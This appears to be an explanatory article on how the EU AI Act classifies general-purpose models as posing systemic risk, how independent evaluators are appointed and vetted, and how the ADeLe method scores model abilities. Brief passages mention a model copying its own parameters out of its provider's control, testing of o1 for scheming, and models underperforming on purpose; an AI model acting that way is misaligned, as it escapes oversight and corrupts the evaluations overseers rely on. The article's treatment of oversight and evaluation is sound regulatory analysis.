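# Independent expert evaluations of general-purpose AI models and their systemic risk

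## What the law asks evaluators to decide

In an independent expert evaluation, outside scientists assess for a regulator what a general-purpose AI model can do and how much harm it could cause across a whole society. A general-purpose model is one that can write, translate, program and answer questions well enough for many companies to build products on it, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers also test their own models, but a regulator deciding which models need stricter supervision cannot rely on their word alone, and it seldom has enough specialists of its own.

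The European Union has the most detailed rules on systemic risk from general-purpose AI models. Its AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts extra duties on companies whose models pose "systemic risk", and the European Commission, the EU's executive, must decide which models those are. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Evaluators measure everything from arithmetic operations to numbers of users in order to answer a few legal questions, and the wording of those questions matters a good deal.

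### Three definitions

Article 3(63) of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can go into many different products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping until they reach the market. The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or person that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for money or free.

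Point 63 does not specify how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must do them. The Commission tried to clarify this in guidelines issued on 18 July 2025 (Reuters, *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply*, 2025). These set out how the Commission interprets the Act, but they are not law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The guidelines' rule of thumb uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's answers to frequent questions, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about 10^23 FLOP to train a model with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers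 inside it). A model above this threshold can still fall outside the definition if its abilities are narrow, and a versatile model can meet the definition with less compute.

Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ..." general-purpose models. This standard moves as models improve, so a model that ranked among the best in 2024 may be nowhere near the best two years later. Lawmakers did not specify which capabilities to compare or how close a score must be to count as a match. Read literally, the definition would cover only models tied for first place, so anyone applying it has to choose a model to compare against and a margin. The usual tool for the comparison is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few thousand exam questions or several hundred faulty programs to repair.

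The definition concerns a model's capability (what it is able to do) rather than its propensity (what it tends to do). A model that could explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen, but that its developer has trained to refuse, has the capability and, most of the time, lacks the propensity. The European Commission considers that such safeguards generally do not change a model's classification. They may reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but the model still presents it. A provider who wants the model out of the class has to show that it would present no systemic risk even without the safeguards. When an evaluator is classifying a model, a refusal is therefore closer to a failed measurement than to a low score. Propensity matters more once a model is in the class and its provider has to work out what it might do in use.

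Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through all the products that others build on the model. The European Commission describes systemic risks more plainly as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from others with an equivalent impact. One of its examples is a model that lowers the barriers to making chemical or biological weapons.

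It is not quite clear whether a model can pose systemic risk through its reach alone. Point 65 requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, so a mediocre model with a hundred million users seems to pose no systemic risk under that wording. But the opening of recital 111, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, treats either high-impact capabilities or a large market impact "due to its reach" as enough. Recitals explain a law's purpose and guide its interpretation but impose no duties of their own. The criteria for designation include user numbers, which fits the recital better, but the question remains open, and a provider of a popular, unremarkable model would have good reason to argue that reach alone is not enough.

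### Two routes into the systemic-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives two routes. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, as judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". Article 51(2) adds a shortcut: the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the guidelines' figure for a general-purpose model. The presumption matters because of who then has to prove what. Above the line the Commission need not run a single test, and it is for the provider to produce evidence that the model is weaker than its compute suggests. (Whether 10^25 is still the right figure is in dispute; Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months.)

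Under Article 51(1)(b), the Commission can itself decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, even if its training compute was lower. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from the scientific panel, the standing group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. In either case it has to take account of seven criteria, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII* reproduces:

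- (a) the number of parameters;
- (b) the quality or size of the training data, measured for example in tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes);
- (c) training compute, or stand-ins for it such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training;
- (d) what kinds of input and output the model handles (text, images, biological sequences and so on), and the state of the art for each kind;
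- (e) benchmark results and other evaluations of capability, including how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use;
- (f) impact on the EU market through reach, which the Act presumes at 10,000 registered business users in the Union;
- (g) the number of registered end-users.

Only the criterion on business users includes a figure, and the annex gives no weights for the criteria. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment" of them, which leaves the Commission a lot of discretion. But the criteria are hard to combine in practice, because a parameter count, a benchmark score and a user count have no common unit. Much of the expert work is an attempt to give the Commission's judgement a firmer basis.

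Expert proposals can become binding through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within three months. Article 51(3) directs the Commission to use them to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when technical progress makes that necessary, and Article 52(4) lets it use them to update Annex XIII. Under Recital 111, the thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and risk. Progress has been slow. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave the systemic-risk criteria lower priority.

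### Notification, objection, designation

The procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page starts with the provider, which has two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets the condition of Article 51(1)(a) or it becomes known that it will. The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before a large pre-training run begins (pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data), so a notification can arrive before there is any model to test. I think lawmakers based the presumption on compute mostly because it can be estimated at that point, before any benchmark scores exist.

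The provider can attach two kinds of argument to its notification. Under Article 52(2), it can accept that the model meets the condition but argue that, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, the model presents no systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines also allow it to contest the presumption itself, with evidence that the model's capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models. This is the first point at which benchmark results have legal weight. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently supported, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and if it accepts them, the duties end only from that day.

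Taken literally, Article 52(1) requires the provider of any model with high-impact capabilities to notify the European Commission, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. In practice, the Commission does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it or take on the extra duties unless it has designated their model. So if a developer finds a way to train a very strong model below that threshold, the Commission or the scientific panel has to notice, and they need their own measurements to do so.

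A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

### What classification costs a provider

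Every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, adds four duties for systemic-risk models. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
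- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion.

The European Commission interprets the incident-reporting duty broadly, to include serious security breaches such as a model copying its own parameters out of the provider's control. Providers of open-source models are normally exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they lose that exemption if the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

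Most of these duties are open-ended, so providers need a way to show that they have done enough. The main way is the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that independent experts drafted in consultation with companies and other interested parties. Its chapters on transparency and copyright address all providers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security addresses only providers of models with systemic risk. A provider that does not sign the Code can use "alternative adequate means" (Article 55(2), in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*), which the Commission then assesses. A provider that complies with a formal European standard is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, but complying with the Code creates no such presumption.

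### Dates, and what the 2026 amendment changed

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, when it also gained powers to evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The guidelines treat all versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as a single model, so a later release may also qualify for the 2027 deadline, even under a new name.

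Days before enforcement began, the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but did not change the rules on classifying models. The list of amendments contains no change to Articles 51, 52 or 55, to Annex XIII or to the three definitions above, and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July still has the 10^25 threshold. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still gives August 2025 as the date for the model duties and August 2026 as the date for the power to fine.

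The Omnibus did change some related rules. The Commission can no longer give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act (a binding measure that puts a law into effect) and instead publishes its assessment of whether the code is adequate. The AI Office also gained wider authority over AI products made by companies in the same corporate group as the provider of the underlying model.

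### Two jobs for experts

Outside scientists have two roles in this scheme, the first of which is to design methods. Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, ran a pool of experts to work out how to tell whether a model is general-purpose or poses systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) credits the pool with informing the July 2025 guidelines. But the pool's six studies present their authors' opinions, and a formula in one of them is not binding unless the Commission adopts it, either in guidelines or, with full legal force, in a delegated act.

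Evaluators' other job is to test a particular model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The question they face may have little to do with classification, because a model can clearly belong to the systemic-risk class while its provider's compliance with Article 55 remains uncertain. The AI Office took a first step toward such evaluations in late August 2026, when it sent providers formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and providers' use of independent external evaluations. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation.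 The experts it appoints would report their findings, and the Commission would still make the legal decision.

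## Who appoints the experts and how their independence is checked

Outside experts take part in EU model evaluations in four ways. The JRC commissions studies from them, the Commission appoints some of them to its scientific panel, the AI Office can bring them in to test a particular model, and providers hire them because the Code of Practice requires it. Providers pay only the last group, but a few people belong to more than one group.

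| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | What the experts deliver | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JRC studies | The JRC, working with the AI Office | The JRC | Proposed methods for classifying models | The six studies of 2025 (an earlier report was internal) |
| Scientific panel | The Commission, after an open call | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | Advice, opinions and formal warnings | Members' names, CVs and interests; opinions, unless confidential |
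| Tests for the Commission | The Commission | The Commission | Tests of a particular model, and tools for such tests | The rules on experts contain no duty to publish |
| Tests for a provider | The provider | The provider | Evidence for the provider's own risk assessment | The Code's appendix on external evaluators contains no duty to publish |

### The Joint Research Centre's pool

The JRC had advised on the AI Act since 2020. After Parliament and the Council agreed on the text in December 2023, the JRC and two outside experts began an internal study of the chapter on general-purpose models. The resulting report, by José Hernández-Orallo and others, offered preliminary thoughts on compute, generality, capabilities and systemic risk, and concluded that the subject needed more scientific work. So the JRC set up its 15-member pool. This history comes from the editors' note at the front of *A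 Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* by Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), one of the six studies.

How the Joint Research Centre (JRC) picked the 15 experts is less clear. The editors mention "diverse expertise and backgrounds", and the JRC described the pool as worldwide when it published the collection on 14 October 2025, but neither account mentions an open call, selection criteria or declarations of interest. The AI Office worked closely with the JRC on the pool and gave input on the studies. The experts contributed to the Commission's guidelines through the public consultation.

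People who write papers on method probably need lighter checks than people who judge one company's model. But a formula for capability could decide which companies fall under the stricter rules, so its authors' employers matter. The acknowledgements in the study by Hobbhahn and colleagues give the three names without employers. Dirk Hovy and Joaquin Vanschoren are academics, at Bocconi University and Eindhoven University of Technology. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour and has had access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Two other authors in the collection, Lorenzo Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo, work at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge.

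The study therefore has university researchers among its authors, along with at least one person whose organisation has relied on developers for access. Someone who read only the study would not learn of this connection. The connection is no evidence of bias, and the study even proposes measures against companies that underperform on purpose.

### The scientific panel

Hobbhahn, Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo have since joined the scientific panel, which has much more detailed rules. Article 68 of the AI Act provides for the panel, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how it works. Members serve in a personal capacity for a renewable term of two years. The Commission decides how many to appoint, up to 60, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

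The European Commission took applications for the scientific panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It announced a full panel of 60 on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. Qualified applicants who were not appointed go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

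At least four-fifths of the panel's members must be nationals of the EU or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and none of these countries may have more than three. Each should have at least one if a suitable candidate applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. When two candidates are equally qualified, the European Commission prefers the one from the underrepresented gender. On the membership list that the Commission updated on 5 November 2026, all 27 EU countries have a member, as do Norway and Iceland. Eleven members, one fewer than the maximum, come from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States. The quota is based on nationality rather than where members work, so the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, counts as Irish although he works at Cambridge, in the same centre as Pacchiardi and Hernández-Orallo.

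Besides issuing formal warnings, the panel advises on classifying models and on methods for evaluating them, and helps national authorities with enforcement. For each task, the Commission may, after consulting the chair, appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. It pays them only if the AI Office requested the task. Members may also start work on their own initiative, including on a formal warning about a dangerous model they suspect the AI Office has overlooked, but the regulation provides no fee for that, only travel and, where appropriate, subsistence expenses.

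An independent member must be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, if this could affect the member's independence, impartiality or objectivity. Deciding whether it could requires judgement. The rule also applies to the individual member, so if a testing organisation has a contract with OpenAI, its staff do not obviously have one.

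Candidates had to submit a declaration of interests with their application. The European Commission's call for members (2025) required them to declare anything that might reasonably appear to compromise their independence, including circumstances relating to close family. Members must update their declarations when circumstances change, and the Commission publishes the declarations with members' CVs. The AI Office can dismiss a member who breaks these rules.

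Most members work in academia, and others in public bodies, independent research or civil society. Some have close ties to the testing business. Besides Hobbhahn, the panel includes Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that the AI Office has hired to develop tests.

*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticises the United Nations' separate panel on AI and distinguishes between independence from industry and independence from governments. The EU's rules protect the first much more strongly. Members of the EU panel may not take instructions from anyone, but the Commission's AI Office and JRC provide its secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the rules of procedure. This arrangement suits a panel that exists to help the AI Office, but it is more awkward if the panel advises that the AI Office has made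 a mistake.

The panel began work only recently. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models. The agenda also included recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and how well people can monitor what models do. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate of Oxford, a panel member, has become Lead Scientific Adviser.

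### Testing a model for the Commission

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) governs the appointment of experts to test a particular model. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, 13 days before its power to carry out such evaluations took effect. There are three ways to appoint someone:

- The Commission can publish an open call with selection criteria. It may use the call to build a standing list, from which it can later pick experts without a new selection.
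- It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly.
- It can buy the service through public procurement under the EU's financial rules.

Appointing a panel member directly is presumably the fastest route, since the Commission has already checked members' expertise and interests. The Commission must then consider whether the test would compromise any work the member is doing for the panel and, if so, give the panel work to someone else. The rules on appointment do not address the reverse case, in which a member helps draft a formal warning about a model and the Commission then wants that member to test it.

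The Commission had already used procurement to prepare for evaluations. In 2025 the AI Office issued a €9,080,000 tender, which the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes as technical assistance for monitoring compliance. The EU's Digital Europe Programme funds it, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, and bids were due by 25 August 2025.

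The tender had six lots. Lot 1 had a budget of about €1.8 million and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Lot 2 covered cyberattacks (€2 million), Lot 3 loss of control over models (€1.8 million) and Lot 4 harmful manipulation (€1.2 million). That left about €2.3 million for Lot 5, on sociotechnical risks such as damage to democratic processes, and Lot 6, on software and cloud infrastructure for testing models that act as agents.

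For each of the five risks, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how harm could occur and what level of capability should cause concern. They then adapt existing public tests and develop new ones. The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, specifies that the new tools are to be "private to the Commission", which should make it harder for providers to train their models on the questions. On request, contractors also carry out more complex evaluations, including adversarial testing (red-teaming) and uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task.

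FAR.AI leads the consortium that won Lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026) lists SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work lasts three years and includes assessments of frontier models. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red-teaming on Lot 4. The consultancy Technopolis Group won the work on sociotechnical risks, with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO and the nonprofit Algorithm Audit. The project runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028, according to Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* (2026). Technopolis earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code of Practice and will now design a toolkit for checking compliance.

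These are small sums for the work involved. Lot 1's budget, split evenly among six organisations over three years, would give each about €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one specialist. Such organisations need other clients or donors, and AI developers are obvious candidates.

### Testers hired by providers

The Code of Practice text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its systemic-risk models, in addition to running its own tests. These external tests are part of the full risk assessment, which the provider must complete before it puts a model on the market and repeat if circumstances change enough. The tender's first four lots cover the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to consider.

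One of the two exceptions is for a model that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model", which may be one of the provider's own earlier models. The new model must not create any materially different way of causing harm, must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks (apart from negligible differences), and must have no other known difference that would materially raise the risk. A company's new flagship would rarely qualify, because it would normally score higher than its predecessor. The exception is more useful for smaller and cheaper versions. The provider makes the comparison itself. Any model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference, even if it never went through the Code's assessment, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

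The second exception applies if a provider cannot find a qualified evaluator. The provider must have searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The drafters evidently expected that there might not be enough qualified evaluators.

Evaluators must have significant expertise in the risk concerned, experience testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets. The provider must give them adequate access, staff support and computing power, and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and results without their express permission. Although the Code calls the evaluators independent, its list of qualifications does not include financial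 independence. A provider chooses its evaluators, pays them and decides whether to hire them again.

Developers used outside testers before the Code existed. In 2024, OpenAI had Apollo Research test its o1 model for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. In 2025, Anthropic gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Opus 4 to test. The Code made this practice a commitment for its signatories.

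### The independence test in the 2026 regulation

An expert who tests a model for the Commission must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, including the rivals of the company under evaluation. Article 3 of the European Commission's 2026 regulation lists what the Commission has to take into account when it judges this:

- shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources;
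- contracts with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the 12 months before the evaluation;
- any earlier appointment to conduct evaluations for the Commission.

The Commission must weigh these facts, but none of them automatically disqualifies an expert. The importance of a contract from eight months ago might depend on whether it provided half an organisation's income or paid for a day's training. The words "at least" also allow the Commission to look back further than a year. It may want to do so for former employees of a developer. Many of them own shares in their old company, and it is unclear whether the test of shared ownership covers a small holding.

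The mention of earlier appointments is harder to interpret. An evaluator who depends on the Commission for repeat work might be reluctant to find that a model is harmless, or to contradict an earlier report. But evaluators also gain experience from earlier appointments, and the regulation does not indicate how many would be too many.

Unlike the rule for panel members, this test works for organisations as well as individuals, since only an organisation can share governance or management with a provider. It therefore closes much of the gap in the panel's rules. The founder of a testing company might meet the panel's requirement by having no personal contract with a developer, but the Commission would have to consider the company's contracts before appointing it to test a model.

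Every appointed expert must make the same kind of declaration of interest as a panel member. A separate article of the 2025 regulation requires these declarations to be published, but only for experts on the panel, and the 2026 regulation does not extend this duty to other experts. The interests of a contractor who tests a model could therefore stay confidential, even though the public can look up those of a panel member who advises on methods.

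A provider can object to the experts appointed to test its model by submitting "reasoned observations", but the Commission may end an appointment on this ground only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The termination clause refers to Article 3(4), although the right to object is in Article 3(5), which looks like a drafting slip.) The high standard of proof makes it difficult for a provider to delay an evaluation by objecting to one expert after another, but a provider with a reasonable but unproven suspicion has to accept the expert. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances change in a way that casts serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to keep information secure.

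### Independence in a small field

The main difficulty is that people learn to test frontier models by testing frontier models, and developers mostly decide who gets to do that before release. The Code makes this worse because it requires providers to hire outside evaluators, and each contract may count against the evaluator for at least a year under the Commission's rules. An organisation that tests every major release for two or three developers might never go 12 months without such a contract. As providers comply better with the Code, the Commission therefore has fewer experienced testers it can appoint without reservations.

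Governments already draw on the same few organisations. SecureBio, a partner in Lot 1, had previously won a contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for similar biological evaluations (SecureBio, 2026). Its partner SaferAI reviewed the risk-assessment methods of the UK's AI Security Institute for about £64,000. The British government justified awarding that contract without competition "for technical reasons" (Find Tender, *Commissioned Review of AISI's Risk Assessment Methodologies*). One small contract does not prove a shortage of experts, but those who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter also describe the market for top technical staff willing to work in government as extremely tight, and point out that the AI Security Institute recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

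The main argument for strict exclusion is that a tester that relies on a developer for contracts or early access has a reason to phrase its findings gently, even if nobody asks it to. Access may matter more than money, because an organisation that loses it can no longer do its work. Ties to one developer could also bias a tester against another, which is why the rule covers contracts with any provider. The Commission's findings may lead to fines or restrictions on a model, so a provider that goes to court would look for any conflict of interest among the experts. A clear ban would be easier to apply and defend than a case-by-case judgement.

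Another argument for exclusion in the case of the tender is that contractors are developing tests that have to stay secret from providers. Someone who works on the Commission's private biological test while advising a developer on biological safeguards could reveal something unintentionally. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk, but a breach would be hard to detect.

Supporters of disclosure can reply that exclusion would often leave the Commission with less capable testers, who are more likely to miss a dangerous capability. Missing one would usually help the provider. University researchers, who make up most of the panel, would remain available, but many of them have not run a long evaluation against a company's newest model. Exclusion could also discourage good organisations from doing the outside testing that the Code requires.

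Disclosure is of little use unless it is specific. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions and publishes no declarations of members' individual interests. They argue that naming donors does not by itself manage their influence, though they do not take the missing details as evidence that anyone has captured the panel. The EU's scientific panel does fairly well on specific disclosure because its members' declarations are public. Evaluators hired by providers and the Commission's other testers do worse.

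Requiring experts to disclose their interests seems easier to justify for the panel, where a formal warning needs a majority of members and one person's ties can do only limited damage. The case for excluding experts with ties is stronger when a single model is tested, because a handful of people may produce the decisive evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to exclude anyone with a recent contract with the provider concerned or a direct competitor, and to publish everyone else's interests. Testers with ties to developers could still help design methods in the open, as the JRC's experts did. The 2026 regulation allows this arrangement but does not require it.

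## Measuring whether a model is general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", but the Act contains no test for this. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), one of the six studies the JRC published, proposes one. The test would measure how difficult a task a model can handle in each of several mental skills, then combine the scores into a yes-or-no answer on whether the model is general-purpose. The paper leaves the final cut-off to the authorities.

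### From 14 abilities to four domains

The list of skills goes back to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence with a general factor at the top, ten broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow abilities at the bottom. In 2021, Tolan and others expanded on it to produce a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI. Burden and colleagues keep four of them:

- attention and search, which means focusing on the relevant part of a stream of information and finding items that meet given criteria;
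- comprehension and expression, which they split into understanding texts and producing them;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, which covers generalising from examples and learning from instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning, which they split into working with numbers and applying rules to premises.

They drop memory, planning, communication, navigation, metacognition (judging what one knows), understanding other minds, emotion and self-control, and the processing of sight, sound and movement.

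The main reason for cutting the 14 domains to four is to give developers less to test. Burden and colleagues also argue that a model can be general-purpose without abilities in some of the dropped domains. For example, a model can write, translate and program without sensorimotor skills. They regard the four domains as a minimum and concede that a different selection may be defensible.

The omission of planning is the hardest to defend, because companies now sell models as agents that work through long tasks on their own. The paper argues that a model's ability to act toward a goal can be judged by whether it completes the tasks in the test. That would be convincing if the tasks were long projects, but the recommended tasks are mostly exam-style questions with a single correct answer.

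Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, instead divide intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. The ADeLe Team, which developed the tests that Burden and colleagues recommend, thinks the initial list matters little, provided that someone checks how well it predicts models' results. That seems right for prediction, but the choice matters more for classification, because a model that is weak at planning benefits from a list that omits planning, and a model with vast knowledge gets no direct credit for it under any of the four domains.

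### How ADeLe rates tasks

Burden and colleagues reject the simplest way to score a model in a domain, which is to average its results on the domain's benchmarks, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how often a guess is right. Benchmarks also do not always test what their designers intended. The ADeLe Team examined 14 benchmarks and found, by its own criteria, that nine measured none of the skills their designers claimed they measured.

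Burden and colleagues therefore recommend Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), a method that rates each task by the skills it demands. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and appeared in *Nature* in 2026. All four JRC study authors also co-wrote that paper, so they are recommending their own work.

ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (the task does not need this skill) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover cognitive skills and five cover knowledge, for instance of natural science or everyday life. The last two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes, which also make it harder. Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example tasks for it. A puzzle in which the solver reads how five groups overlap and works out what follows about two of them might be at level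 4 for logical reasoning and level 0 for understanding other minds. A separate measure records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing.

Zhou and colleagues used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to rate the tasks. They gave it one rubric and one task at a time and instructed it to reason step by step, then give a whole number from 0 to 5. They started with 21,996 tasks from 20 existing benchmarks and removed those with doubtful answers or ambiguous wording, as well as those on which two AI graders disagreed about whether an answer was right. That left 16,108 tasks and 289,944 ratings.

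To check the ratings, five of the paper's authors rated 900 cases, with three rating each case, and settled their disagreements by discussion or majority vote. Their agreement with GPT-4o averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. Agreement on the scales for the four domains ranged from 0.82 (conceptualisation) to 0.94 (verbal expression). People who know the rubrics less well than the authors might agree less often.

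An official test would have to use one fixed version of the rater, because a different model might rate the same task at a different level. It would also be slightly awkward for the AI Office to measure models with a tool made by OpenAI, a company it supervises.

### From test results to an ability score

Suppose an evaluator wants a model's score for logical reasoning. The steps are:

1. Take all tasks at level 3 for logical reasoning and discard any that demand more than level 3 of another skill. A legal puzzle that needs level 5 knowledge of law drops out, because a model might fail it through ignorance of the law.
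2. Calculate the share of the remaining tasks that the model gets right.
3. Do the same for the other levels.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve through the results.

The curve has the form

p(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a)))

where p is the chance of success, d the level of demand, s the steepness of the curve and a the ability score. When d equals a, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The ability score is therefore the level at which the model succeeds on half the tasks. (Zhou and colleagues actually calculate the area under the curve, which gives nearly the same number unless the curve is very flat.)

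Their example is the knowledge of natural science in Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. After the discarding step, 3,785 of the 16,108 tasks remain. The model gets 62% of them right, and its ability score is 4.3. If someone copied the 699 hardest tasks 500 times, the percentage would fall below 40%, but the score would stay at 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

The score also does not depend on which other models took the test, whereas the capability indices that combine benchmark results shift as new models are added. This independence suits Article 3(63), which, unlike the definition of high-impact capabilities, does not compare a model with the most advanced ones.

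But 50% is a low bar for "competently", and two models with the same ability score can differ a lot on easier tasks. If two models both score 4, but one has a steepness of 1 and the other a steepness of 2, the formula gives them failure rates of 12% and about 2%, respectively, on level 2 tasks. That difference would matter to a company choosing a model for routine work.

The method is weakest at measuring writing. Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, because AI graders cannot mark them reliably. In the version of the results that the ADeLe Team reproduces, about 290 tasks remain for verbal expression after the discarding step, compared with nearly 2,000 for attention, and one level of verbal expression has only one task. The battery therefore provides little evidence of whether a model can write a decent report, which is a large part of what makes a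 language model general-purpose.

It also lacks tasks difficult enough for the strongest models. OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the 2025 experiments, averages 5.33 across the four domains. This is above the highest rating that GPT-4o could give a task, so the score depends on extrapolating the curve. Models have improved greatly since those experiments. This matters less for classification, because the cut-offs under discussion are lower.

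### Predicting results on new tasks

If the levels reflect real skills, they should help predict how a model will do on tasks it has not attempted. Zhou and colleagues tested this with an "assessor", a small statistical model that uses a task's 18 ratings and its guessing measure to estimate the chance that a particular AI model will succeed. They trained one assessor for each of 15 models.

The researchers scored the assessors by AUROC, the probability that an assessor gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen task that the model solved than to a randomly chosen task that it failed. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average, weighted toward the more accurate models, was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when the researchers held back whole tasks from training, and 0.75 when they held back whole benchmarks.

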